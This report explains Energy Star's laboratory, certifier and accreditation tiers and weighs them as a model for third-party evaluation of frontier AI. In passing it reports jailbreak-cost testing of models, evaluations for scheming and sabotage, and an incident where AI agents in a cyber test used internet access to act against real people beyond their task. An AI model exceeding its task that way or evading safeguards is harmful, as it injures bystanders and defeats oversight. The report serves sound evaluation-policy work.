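# Energy Star's accreditation system as a model for third-party evaluation of frontier AI

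## What third-party evaluation and accreditation mean

In third-party evaluation of AI, an organisation independent of both the developer and its customers tests an AI model or examines the developer's safeguards. In accreditation, another body examines the testers and attests that they are competent and impartial. Many industries use the two together. A well-known example is Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, began to require outside certification of product test data. Accreditation bodies such as A2LA check the laboratories and certifiers that do this work. Outside testing of frontier AI is growing, but so far there is very little accreditation of the testers.

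"Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually define them by the amount of computing used in training, often with a revenue test for the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines them by performance, counting a system as frontier if its scores across a wide range of general benchmarks are at most a year behind those of the best current system. Under that definition, an unchanged model can stop being frontier because its rivals improve.

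### What an evaluation looks like

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Most third-party evaluation so far has measured what models can do, while a smaller share has measured how well developers' safeguards work.

On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a dangerous-capability test in which AI models tried to break into a simulated corporate network without human help. AISI built the network, called Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. It had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run,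 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

The test conditions matter as much as the score. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards because this kind of test is meant to show what a model could do if its protections failed. No security team was watching the simulated network, so the result is weaker evidence about a defended company. Thesis9 notes that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which was a flaw in the laboratory's work rather than a choice about what to measure.

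A safeguard test attacks a model with its protections left on. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably "jailbreak" each one, meaning to get past its refusals and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

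A finding that a safeguard "held" is best read as a statement about how much effort testers spent trying to break it. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledged that every system AISI had tested remained open to some form of bypass. But Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one general method for getting round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Evaluators therefore need to report the hours or dollars spent on each safeguard test before anyone can compare the results.

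A developer who announces that "external experts tested the model" could mean that they tested its capabilities or that they tested its safeguards. Neither test can replace the other, because a model's capabilities don't determine how strong its safeguards are.

### Who the evaluators are

Two government bodies do much of the best-known work. The UK's AISI dates from November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 models by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It sometimes gets access to models before the public does, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes one such pre-release test. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The two worked together in July 2026 on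 NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a benchmark of whether a model can build a complete working attack from a given software vulnerability.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, highlights two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. METR evaluates models' ability to carry out AI research autonomously. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the model's developers did not intend. FAR.AI is another private evaluator. Brundage and colleagues count the founding of the AI Evaluator Forum among the field's recent advances.

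The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, says that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that results are hard to compare because no technical standards exist for evaluating frontier capabilities. It also describes three reasons for a developer to hire an outsider. The first is to confirm the developer's own tests, by repeating them or reviewing the method. The second is to investigate the question with the outsider's own methods. The third is to supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist who helps to design an internal test. All three are called third-party assessment, although an outsider in the third role is closer to a contractor than to an independent judge.

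### Four jobs

Product safety and trade have settled terms for this. Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), gives the example of a standard for water pipes, which sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and the method for testing it. Such a standard involves four separate jobs.

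In a certification scheme for pipe, for example, the scheme owner writes or adopts the specification and makes the rules for the other parties. A test laboratory puts a sample of pipe under pressure and reports the figure. Testing in the formal sense only produces information, so the laboratory does not state whether the pipe passes. A certification body reviews the evidence, decides whether the pipe meets the requirement, and issues a certificate if it does. An accreditation body examines the laboratory and the certification body, rather than the pipe, and attests that each is competent to do its task.

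The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish international standards for three of these four kinds of body.

| Job | Body | Standard for that body | In Energy Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the specification and run the scheme | Scheme owner | None of the three | EPA |
| Run the test | Test laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratories, some of them manufacturers' own |
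| Decide whether the result meets the specification | Certification body | ISO/IEC 17065 | Independent product certifiers |
| Check that testers and certifiers are fit | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | A2LA, among others |

One organisation may do more than one of these jobs. A certification body may own a scheme, for example, and a manufacturer may run a laboratory. Outsiders need to be able to tell which job an organisation was doing when it made a given statement.

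In frontier AI, it is often hard to tell testing, writing specifications and certification apart. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard together with a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards, so the same organisation ran the test and drafted a specification. AISI's Zero Energy exercise was a test in the strict sense. No common specification states how well a model may do at breaking into a network, so a certifier could compare the exercise's result only with the thresholds that individual developers set for themselves.

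Competent laboratories, certifiers and accreditors cannot make up for a poor specification. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a coffee pot tested against a standard that covers only its electrical cord. The laboratory may do excellent work and the certificate may be accurate, but the heating element could still be dangerous.

### What the three standards require

ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for the "competence, impartiality and consistent operation" of laboratories of any size (ISO/IEC, 2017). It requires a laboratory to be able to produce valid results consistently. The standard covers non-standard test methods as well as established ones, which matters for a field with few established methods. Each accreditation has a scope, which lists the specific tests that an accreditation body has found the laboratory competent to perform. For example, accreditation to measure the electricity use of refrigerators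 does not cover televisions.

ISO/IEC 17065 requires product certifiers to be competent and consistent, and to make decisions free of commercial and financial pressure. EVS's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), an Estonian catalogue entry for the standard, adds that certification under it is by definition a third-party activity and that the certifier may be a government body or a private one. The current edition dates from 2012 and is due for revision (ISO/IEC, 2012). A final draft of the next edition was open for public comment until 28 October 2026, according to the German standards institute DIN (2026).

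ISO/IEC 17011 applies the same requirements to accreditation bodies. They must be independent of the laboratories and certifiers they assess and of their clients, which in an AI scheme would include the model developers. *ISO/IEC 17011*, a summary by the American accreditation body ANAB, adds that accreditation bodies normally do not distribute profits and that they regularly reassess the organisations they accredit.

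Formally, accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, but staff of other accreditation bodies also evaluate them against the standard. Bodies that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, so a test report from one country can be accepted in another without a second test.

For years, two organisations ran these agreements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered certification. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both, with one recognition arrangement instead of two. Existing accreditations carry over, and ILAC and IAF marks stay valid during the transition. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, published by the British accreditation body UKAS,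 reports that the new body has used the short name Global ACI since mid-April 2026 and has members from 142 countries. Older documents, including many that describe Energy Star, refer to ILAC and IAF.

Accreditation bodies inspect one another, and no higher authority oversees them unless a government adds one. In Energy Star, the EPA is that authority, because it decides which accreditation bodies to recognise.

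### Testing a product, certifying a system, auditing a claim

Everything above concerns products. Proposals for AI oversight also draw on two other traditions, often using the same terms.

One is the certification of management systems, the policies and procedures through which an organisation pursues some aim, such as quality or information security. A certificate attests that these exist and meet a standard, which for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) points out that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results, and that an audit of its management system will not catch this. Certifiers of management systems also work under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, so accreditation for that work does not show that a body can test a model.

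The other tradition comes from accountancy. An independent practitioner examines the evidence for a company's claim against agreed criteria and gives an opinion that others can rely on. The main international standard for claims outside financial accounts is ISAE 3000. It requires claims to be precise, because "the system is fair" is too vague to audit, whereas a claim about selection rates within a stated tolerance can be checked. Brown, whose firm BABL AI sells such audits and so has a financial interest, proposes building AI assurance on this standard. Brown's best evidence, which also gives reason for caution, comes from the audits that the European Union required of very large online platforms, using a method modelled on ISAE 3000. Auditors coped well with questions of procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved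 because hardly any criteria existed for doing so.

METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage belongs to this family. METR examined a developer's argument about risk rather than putting a model through a fixed test. Brundage and colleagues regard the review as one of the first real frontier AI audits, and their proposal combines several of these traditions. Their auditors would verify a developer's claims, evaluate its models, and judge its security and decision-making as a whole, because they think risk arises from the company's computers and governance as well as from the model. This meaning of "audit" is far broader than the one in the ISO vocabulary, where an audit is one method of gathering evidence, alongside testing and inspection.

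The differences affect how much AI evaluation can borrow from Energy Star. Energy Star's laboratories and certifiers assess products, and the nearest equivalent in AI is a defined test on a defined model. The more a proposal involves judging a whole company, the less of Energy Star's system applies directly.

### Whether the evaluator was fit

Even the most experienced evaluators need their competence checked. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it then made: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a rethink of how it designs them. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its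 evaluation work. To its credit, AISI reported its own failure and published its remedies. But it also set its own conditions for resuming, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, whereas an accredited laboratory would also have had to satisfy an outside assessor.

Developers' announcements usually give readers little information about outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's behaviour and risks, sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them and often leave out their methods. In January 2026 they called for an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, and the Frontier Model Forum also lists accreditation as work still to be done. Energy Star has an answer, of a kind, to a question that remains open for AI, which is how to show that the outside body a developer cites was fit to check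 its model.

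## How Energy Star's three-tier system works

Since 1 January 2011, the EPA has required Energy Star's test laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies to meet written conditions. Before that, according to ENERGY STAR's *Third-Party Certification Documentation (Archives)*, the EPA qualified products itself using manufacturers' data, a process that congressional investigators found in 2010 to be open to fraud. Taking one refrigerator model from its first test to its label and a possible retest involves nearly every part of the current system.

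### The pass mark and the first test

A manufacturer knows the efficiency limit its product must meet before it books a test. Under ENERGY STAR's *Refrigerators & Freezers Key Product Criteria*, a refrigerator of 7.75 cubic feet or more must use 10% less energy than the federal minimum efficiency standard allows. The Energy Department sets that standard, which varies with the refrigerator's size, door layout, defrosting system and ice maker. If the standard allows such a refrigerator 500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, the Energy Star limit is 450 kWh. The EPA excludes some products, including wine refrigerators and anything above 39 cubic feet.

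The company that owns the refrigerator's brand signs a partnership agreement with the EPA and takes the model to a laboratory that the EPA recognises. A laboratory usually gains recognition by being accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard, by an accreditation body that the EPA also recognises. The EPA's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Laboratories for the ENERGY STAR Program* sets out what a laboratory must agree to in writing. The laboratory must have a separate procedure for each accredited test method, describing how its own staff will run the test on its own equipment, and must keep all its original observations, data and calculations.

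The laboratory's scope of accreditation must record its competence in the Energy Star methods it intends to use. When the EPA revises a specification, the laboratory must follow the current version, but it has to amend its scope only if the revision calls for a different test method. This saves laboratories and accreditation bodies a lot of paperwork. Evaluators of frontier AI would save less under a similar rule, because their test methods change so often.

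To show that it is impartial, a laboratory must be able to produce an organisation chart showing that the people who run and check tests are free from improper influence, along with records of internal audits, customer complaints and the corrections that followed. Test records must name the staff who took part. Employees must pass regular ethics and compliance audits, and the laboratory must have a working channel for reporting pressure to change a result. If anyone tries to hide or influence a result, the laboratory must tell the EPA and the Energy Department immediately. Most of this evidence shows that a laboratory has procedures for resisting pressure, which is easier to document than whether it has resisted pressure in practice.

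The EPA can also check the work more directly. It may send someone to a test, but only as an observer. Laboratories must also take part in proficiency testing, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare results, but only when the EPA or the Energy Department thinks it necessary. A laboratory whose results are outliers must explain what it will do about them.

### How accreditation bodies check the laboratory

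An accreditation body must carry out a complete on-site assessment of the laboratory. Its assessors need training in Energy Star's requirements as well as in the general standard. They examine the laboratory's competence in each relevant test method and review its impartiality file. The EPA's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Accreditation Bodies* forbids accreditation until the laboratory has fixed every fault the assessors found. The accreditation body cannot delegate the accreditation decision.

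An accreditation body must notify the EPA immediately in writing, and update its website, if it takes any action that harms a recognised laboratory's accreditation. On request, it must also give the EPA its assessment documents, including lists of faults and plans for correcting them. Laboratories agree to this disclosure as a condition of recognition, so the accreditation body cannot cite confidentiality to withhold a problem from the EPA. Accreditation bodies also brief the agency on common faults and on test methods that laboratories interpret differently.

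EPA staff may watch an assessment but may not take part. They must agree on the timing with the accreditation body, so the assessors know in advance when EPA will be watching.

These conditions for accreditation bodies cover their work on laboratories. For certifiers, the EPA relies more on the international system described in the previous section. A certifier must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, by a signatory to the international recognition agreement. The EPA also sets its own conditions for certifiers.

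### The certifier's review

The manufacturer then hires a certification body. The EPA's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Certification Bodies* (2015) requires this body to confirm that all the data came from a recognised laboratory. It must also apply the same conditions to reports from every recognised laboratory, whoever owns it.

The EPA's *Standard Operating Procedure for Certification and Verification of Products* (2025) sets out a checklist for the review. The test report must give the dates of testing, the edition of the test method, the temperature and humidity in the room, and the names and signatures of the test engineers. It must also include photographs clear enough to identify every unit tested. The certifier rechecks the calculations and the rounding, and checks that the manufacturer isn't advertising a better figure than the laboratory measured, such as lower energy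 use for a refrigerator. The manufacturer may advertise a worse figure.

One item on the checklist makes it harder for manufacturers to shop around for a lenient certifier. Certifiers report products they found ineligible, and the EPA keeps a shared list. A certifier who finds the refrigerator on that list can still approve it, but should first find out why the earlier application failed and make sure the manufacturer has dealt with the problem. AI developers currently have no equivalent constraint when they choose among evaluators.

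Certifiers decide whether a product meets the specification, but they may not interpret the specification themselves. They must send questions about test methods and eligibility to the EPA and abide by its answers. Laboratories and accreditation bodies have a similar duty when a test method is unclear. Without this rule, the more than twenty certifiers could gradually come to interpret the same standard differently.

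The certifier must keep each test report for five years or for as long as the certification lasts, whichever is longer. The EPA may examine any information behind a decision and audit the certifier's work at any time. If a later test casts doubt on an old approval, the EPA can use these records to reconstruct how the certifier reached it.

### One test for a family of models

Manufacturers often sell one design in several versions, and testing every version would be expensive. Where a specification permits it, a manufacturer can have one representative model tested and use the test report to get the whole product family certified. The certifier must use the EPA's definitions to check which models belong to the family and whether the tested model represents them.

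For refrigerators, the equivalent of a family is the "basic model". The EPA's *ENERGY STAR Program Requirements for Residential Refrigerators and Freezers* defines this as all units of one product type from one manufacturer that share a primary energy source and have essentially identical characteristics affecting energy use. Changing the door colour would not normally create a new basic model, but fitting a less efficient compressor would.

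The saving carries a risk for the manufacturer. The EPA's *CB Training Presentation* (2016) warns certifiers that if one model fails a later test and loses the label, the whole family may be affected. An AI certificate would also need to define a model family, because developers release models in several versions and it would have to be clear which ones the tested version represented.

### Manufacturers' own laboratories

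A manufacturer may test the refrigerator in its own laboratory. If that laboratory is accredited and EPA-recognized, its reports count the same as an independent laboratory's. The EPA makes an exception for manufacturers' laboratories without accreditation if a certifier oversees them.

The certifier first assesses the laboratory on site against ISO/IEC 17025, including its equipment, calibration, staff and procedures. It can then run either a witnessed or a supervised programme. In a witnessed programme, the certifier's staff check all critical aspects of the tests and are present when the laboratory takes the final readings. In a supervised programme, they also start by witnessing tests, but may attend fewer as they gain confidence in the laboratory. They must still audit it on site at least once a year and supervise product testing during the visit. An accredited laboratory can join only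 a supervised programme, because it has already passed much of the scrutiny that witnessing is meant to provide.

In both programmes the certifier must "assume full responsibility for the validity of the test results". It must monitor the laboratory's impartiality and keep records showing that the data are unbiased. The EPA may also order proficiency testing against an independent laboratory. A certifier can accept data only from laboratories in its own programme, so a manufacturer cannot get its laboratory approved by one certifier and then submit the data to another.

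The EPA says it lets companies use in-house laboratories to give them, and small businesses in particular, more choice. In a 2025 filing it estimated that it would receive 24 applications a year to recognise laboratories in these certifier-run programmes, compared with 38 from laboratories applying in the ordinary way. The programmes are therefore a substantial part of the system, and they weaken the separation between the tiers because the certifier does the accreditation body's job for an unaccredited laboratory and then judges that laboratory's data. Taking full responsibility gives the certifier a strong reason to be careful, but it doesn't replace a second organisation's judgement. The nearest AI equivalent would be a developer running a dangerous-capability test on its own computers while an accredited evaluator watched and vouched for the result.

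### From certificate to label

Once the certifier approves the refrigerator, it sends the model's details and energy figures to the EPA through an automated data exchange. The EPA's software checks that the data are complete and that the organisations named in them have the right credentials, so no EPA official needs to reread the laboratory report. The model then enters the agency's public database, which is updated daily, and the manufacturer can attach the label.

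A shopper who looks up a certified refrigerator sees an EPA listing. Certifiers may not use their own marks to show that a product qualifies for Energy Star, so they cannot compete by offering a more prestigious version of the label.

### Retesting products on sale

A certificate describes the units tested in the laboratory, so Energy Star uses verification testing to check whether the refrigerators in shops perform as well. Each year a certifier must retest at least 10% of the distinct refrigerator models it has certified. According to Energy Star, the minimum is 5% for some other categories, including computers and televisions. A family counts as one model, but the certifier may test any member of it.

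The EPA may nominate up to half of the models for testing in each category, and the certifier chooses the rest at random. The agency and certifiers look for manufacturers with earlier failures, models that sell in large numbers, and complaints from consumers or regulators. The EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing Supplement* (2022) adds that utilities and others who run energy-saving schemes can also suggest products. This mixture makes sense because nominations direct tests to likely problems, and random selection means that no manufacturer can count on being left out. One gap is that a manufacturer can have a model excused if a certifier obtained that model, or another from its family, for testing the year before.

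The certifier should buy the refrigerator from a shop or an online retailer if it can, then from a warehouse, and from the production line only as a last resort. A manufacturer that supplied its own sample could pick an unusually good unit or adjust one for the test, and buying from a shop makes both much harder. The manufacturer has to name at least three places that stock the model, but it may not choose the unit.

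Some products are too expensive to buy this way or are made only to order. For computer servers, vending machines and some other categories, certifiers may take units from the production line and watch the test in the manufacturer's laboratory. Otherwise, the retest takes place in an independent laboratory in North America, unless the EPA grants an exception. Frontier AI models would pose a problem for this approach, because an evaluator cannot buy a copy of a closed model and test it elsewhere.

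The brand owner pays for verification testing, according to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products*, and certifiers must disclose their fee structures. The brand owner doesn't choose the model, unit or date for the test, but it does choose the certifier and can switch to another one later. The Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) describes a second set of tests, which the Energy Department pays for and aims at products with a history of failure, new technology or known performance problems.

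The certifier that approved our refrigerator might never retest it, because appliance makers can instead take part in a verification programme run by their trade association, the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers (AHAM). AHAM samples products at a rate of 10% and states explicitly that the programme does not certify anything.

### How far a refrigerator can miss

Refrigerators from the same production line vary in how much electricity they use, and measurements are imperfect, so the EPA has rules for deciding when a poor result counts as a failure. The rules depend on how the manufacturer first qualified the model. If the manufacturer relied on a single unit, the retest also uses a single unit, which must meet the specification with no tolerance.

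If the manufacturer qualified the model on several units, the certifier obtains four at once and tests one as a spot check. Under the EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing for Certification Bodies* (2024), the model passes if this unit misses the limit by less than 5%. With the 450 kWh limit in the earlier example, a unit that used 468 kWh would be 4% over and pass. One that used 477 kWh would be 6% over, and the laboratory would have to test the other three. The manufacturer doesn't learn the spot-check result until all four tests are finished.

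The certifier next compares the average of the four units with an upper limit. For a limit on energy consumption, the calculation is:

$$\bar{x} \leq \min\left(L + 3.182\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{4}},\; 1.05L\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average consumption of the four units, $L$ is the Energy Star limit, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the units differ. The number 3.182 comes from a standard statistical table for samples of four. The average can exceed the limit by slightly more when the units vary more, because it is then a less certain estimate for the model as a whole, but it can never exceed the limit by more than 5%.

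Suppose the four refrigerators use 477, 455, 465 and 459 kWh. Their average is 464 kWh, and the formula gives an upper limit of about 465 kWh, so the model narrowly passes. If the results had been closer together around the same average, the allowance would have been smaller and the model could have failed.

These rules favour the manufacturer in doubtful cases. The refrigerator would keep its label after a spot-check result of 472 kWh, even though the tested unit used only 5.6% less energy than the legal limit and the label is meant to indicate 10% less. But the EPA set and published the tolerance in advance, so neither side can argue for a different one after seeing the result.

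### Challenges and design changes

Besides random retests, every certifier must have a procedure for challenge testing, which lets an outsider dispute a product's performance. The challenger may be a competitor, who often has the expertise to notice an implausible energy figure and a commercial reason to complain. The certifier first decides whether the challenge has merit. It is not allowed to make the challenger reveal the details to the challenged company, which gives the challenger some protection against retaliation.

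Manufacturers also change their products after certification. The refrigerator's maker must tell its certifier about any change that could stop the model from meeting the specification, such as different insulation. The certifier then requires new tests of the affected performance and evaluates the results. This EPA rule relies on the manufacturer to recognise and report the change, and verification testing is the main safeguard if the manufacturer fails to do so. This reliance would be a more serious weakness in AI, where a developer can alter a model or its safeguards without visibly changing the product.

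### What happens after a failure

When a retest shows a failure, the certifier has 20 business days from the laboratory's report to issue its own final report. It must then notify the EPA within two business days. It may not tell the manufacturer before it tells the EPA, so the certifier and manufacturer cannot settle the matter privately.

The EPA informs the manufacturer, who has 20 days to respond in writing and can submit further evidence. The agency may consult the Energy Department about the test method or ask for more evaluation. Under the EPA's *Disqualification Procedures* (2018), a manufacturer who loses a dispute can appeal, and the EPA will consider new information or look at the testing in more detail. The certifier's deadlines are short, but the EPA can extend the time for resolving a case, so the whole process may take much longer.

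Once the EPA treats the failing result as final, the certifier has two business days to decertify the refrigerator. The manufacturer must stop using the voluntary label on it and take any other corrective action the EPA orders. If the same results suggest that the refrigerator also breaks the legally binding federal minimum standard, the case goes to the Energy Department, which can begin its own enforcement tests.

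### The EPA's place in the system

The EPA recognises accreditation bodies, laboratories and certifiers that meet its conditions, but it doesn't accredit anyone. It relies on accreditation bodies for most of the detailed work of judging competence. In the EPA's *Application for Recognition of Certification Bodies*, the applicant supplies a document for each condition, and EPA staff mark whether each document conforms.

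As scheme owner, the EPA has sole responsibility for the criteria that products must meet. In 2012 the American National Standards Institute, an accreditation body, confirmed in a letter that the international rules for certifiers allowed this. The EPA also interprets its specifications and decides whether a failed product loses the label. The Energy Department is due to take over leadership of the programme by July 2027, so some agreements that now name only the EPA will need changing.

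The EPA runs a large system with a small staff by delegating the rest. In its 2025 filing, the EPA counted about 1,500 manufacturers and more than 45,000 certified models in over 65 product categories, with around 13,000 products newly certified each year. ENERGY STAR lists more than 20 certification bodies and more than 500 recognised laboratories, and certifiers retested over 1,200 products in 2023. The EPA estimated that its own staff's work on the applications, product data and other information it collects costs about $621,000 a year.

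## How well Energy Star's system has performed

Between June 2009 and March 2010, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, applied for the Energy Star label for products that did not exist and got it for most of them. The EPA ended self-certification within a year. There is much less evidence on how the new system has worked since then.

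### The undercover test

For *Energy Star Program* (2010), GAO invented four manufacturers that had websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones but no factories. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Nobody from the programme phoned them or visited their addresses, and they could download the label before they had any approved products.

The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within 24 hours. It also approved a gas-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The clock's efficiency figures were plausible, so the automated system did not flag them, and EPA officials conceded that probably nobody had read the description. Staff questioned a dehumidifier that was 20% more efficient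 than any similar product on their list, but accepted an e-mail confirming the figure.

Energy Star required independent verification for only four of the 20 products:

| Fictitious product | Verification required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilating fan | Listing by the Home Ventilating Institute | Officials asked the institute, which had not tested the fan, and rejected it |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | Certification by a designated, accredited laboratory | Officials rejected it for lack of laboratory results |
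| Room air cleaner | An ozone safety standard set by Underwriters Laboratories (UL) | Investigators left the UL file number blank and gave an assurance by e-mail; officials approved it |
| Decorative light string | Independent test results | Investigators sent results from an invented laboratory and got no answer |

GAO concluded that the check worked for the fan and the bulb because Energy Star had chosen the verifying firm. Applicants cannot invent a friendly laboratory when the programme makes that choice. But Energy Star had also designated UL, and the air cleaner was still approved because nobody asked UL about it. The programme needed both to choose the verifier and to confirm that it had done the work, as the present system requires. An AI developer's statement that a named evaluator tested its model needs the same confirmation from the evaluator.

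The investigators picked products partly to probe particular controls and made sure that the claimed efficiency figures met the specifications. They showed that a dishonest company could easily get the label, but they did not look for companies that had done so. The 15 approvals out of 20 therefore do not show how common fraud was. The investigators also did not test the checks that Energy Star ran on products already in shops.

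### The end of self-certification

Those later checks were also sparse. *ENERGY STAR Label Needs to Assure Superior Energy Conservation Performance* (2010), a report by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that the agency did no verification testing in the programme's first ten years. In fiscal 2006 the EPA set aside $70,000 of its roughly $18.2 million product-labelling budget for such tests. By the end of that year it had tested 160 models in total, when the label covered roughly 44,000.

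The EPA assumed that manufacturers would test their rivals' products and report any that failed, but the inspector general found that the agency could not give an example. The Energy Department had at least one case. According to GAO, competitors' complaints about LG refrigerators led to a 2008 agreement with LG on how to test them. Competitors can be useful informants only if they have the equipment to run the test and stand to gain from reporting the result.

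The EPA and the Energy Department had already agreed in September 2009 to require testing in accredited laboratories, and the undercover investigation made them move faster. On 14 April 2010 they announced changes to the certification process, which they described in *U.S. EPA, DOE Announce Changes to Bolster ENERGY STAR Program* as accelerating work they had begun over the previous months. According to the trade publication ACHR News (2010), manufacturers immediately had to submit complete laboratory reports and wait for EPA approval before using the label. The EPA also stopped relying on automated approval, which had let the alarm clock through.

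This was a stopgap, because EPA staff could not review laboratory reports for tens of thousands of models indefinitely. In June, EPA's *Key Milestones for Implementing Enhanced Qualification Testing Requirements* (2010) set a timetable for handing the work to recognised laboratories and outside certifiers by the end of the year. The agency met that timetable and built the three-tier system in well under a year. However, it could draw on existing laboratories, certifiers and test methods, and AI evaluation has far fewer of these.

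### What retesting found in 2023

Certifiers completed verification tests on 1,218 models in 2023, and the EPA disqualified 74 models that year, according to the EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products*. The agency gives a compliance rate of 94%, which is one minus the ratio of disqualifications to tests.

The 6% failure rate among retested models does not apply to all labelled products, because up to half of those models are EPA nominations aimed at likely problems. Suppose certifiers tested 600 nominated models, of which 60 failed, and 600 random ones, of which 12 failed. The combined failure rate would be 6%, but the rate among the random models, which is the better guide to the market, would be only 2%. The EPA's summary does not separate the two groups, so readers cannot calculate the actual rate for random models. Publishing the random results separately would take very little effort and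 be far more informative. An AI scheme that retested certified models could do this from the start.

The two numbers also cover different sets of products. The EPA warns that a model disqualified in 2023 may have failed its test in an earlier year, because disputes and appeals take time. Some models that failed in 2023 will likewise have lost the label in a later year.

The tolerance described in the previous section pushes the figure in the opposite direction, because some models pass despite slightly missing the limit. Other features of the system make the figure harder to interpret. Certifiers must retest between 5% and 20% of models, depending on the category, so the overall rate gives extra weight to the categories they test most heavily. The rate also counts models rather than units sold, so a failed refrigerator model affects it equally whether it sold well or not at all.

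More recent figures are hard to find. ENERGY STAR's archive has a summary for every year from 2011 to 2022, but in May 2026 the latest year on the programme's page about integrity efforts was still 2023.

### The light-bulb problem

Lighting accounted for most of the disqualifications in 2023 but only about a tenth of the tests.

| Product group | Models tested in 2023 | Models disqualified in 2023 |
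|---|---:|---:|
| Lamps (mostly bulbs) | 21 | 18 |
| Luminaires (light fittings) | 79 | 25 |
| Decorative light strings | 32 | 2 |
| All other products | 1,086 | 29 |
| Total | 1,218 | 74 |

Because bulbs are disqualified some time after they fail, 18 out of 21 is not their failure rate. But the delay alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the problem was an old one. The EPA has published special reports on bulb testing since 2011, and ENERGY STAR acknowledges that bulbs had "disproportionate disqualification rates" compared with other product groups.

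The rates also varied among the companies that made the bulbs. Many lighting brands sell bulbs made by another firm, so disqualifying one brand's bulb does little about a badly run factory that also supplies other brands. From 2013, the EPA therefore added requirements for compact fluorescent bulbs. If a manufacturer had a poor record, brands selling its bulbs had to put other models from that manufacturer through extra tests and document improvements in its quality control. ENERGY STAR reports that the disqualification rate for compact fluorescent bulbs then "decreased meaningfully", but it gives no figure, and other changes in the bulb market could have contributed. The EPA later extended its closer oversight to LED bulbs, which in 2023 still had more disqualifications than any product except luminaires.

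AI has a similar supply chain, since many companies sell products built on one developer's model. The bulb rules suggest that if an evaluator found a dangerous weakness in one of those products, it should test the others that share the model rather than wait for each to fail.

The EPA ended its specifications for lamps and most luminaires on 31 December 2024. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to past gains in lighting efficiency, not to the failures. Later compliance rates should therefore look better even if no product improves. Leaving lamps and luminaires out of the 2023 figures would raise that year's rate from 94% to about 97%.

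### Did the reform produce better products?

A simple before-and-after comparison makes the reform look harmful. In 2009, when manufacturers still certified their own products, the EPA's inspector general bought 120 labelled products and had NIST test them. The sample covered 60 models, two units of each, split equally among computer monitors, printers and DVD products. *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) reports that 118 of the 120, or 98%, met the specification. The two that failed were printers of the same model, which took too long to enter sleep mode.

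In its reply to GAO the following year, the EPA cited a 2009 review in which 98% of tested products complied, according to Builder's *Government Fortifies Energy Star Product Testing*. The year and percentage match the inspector general's sample, so the two are probably the same study.

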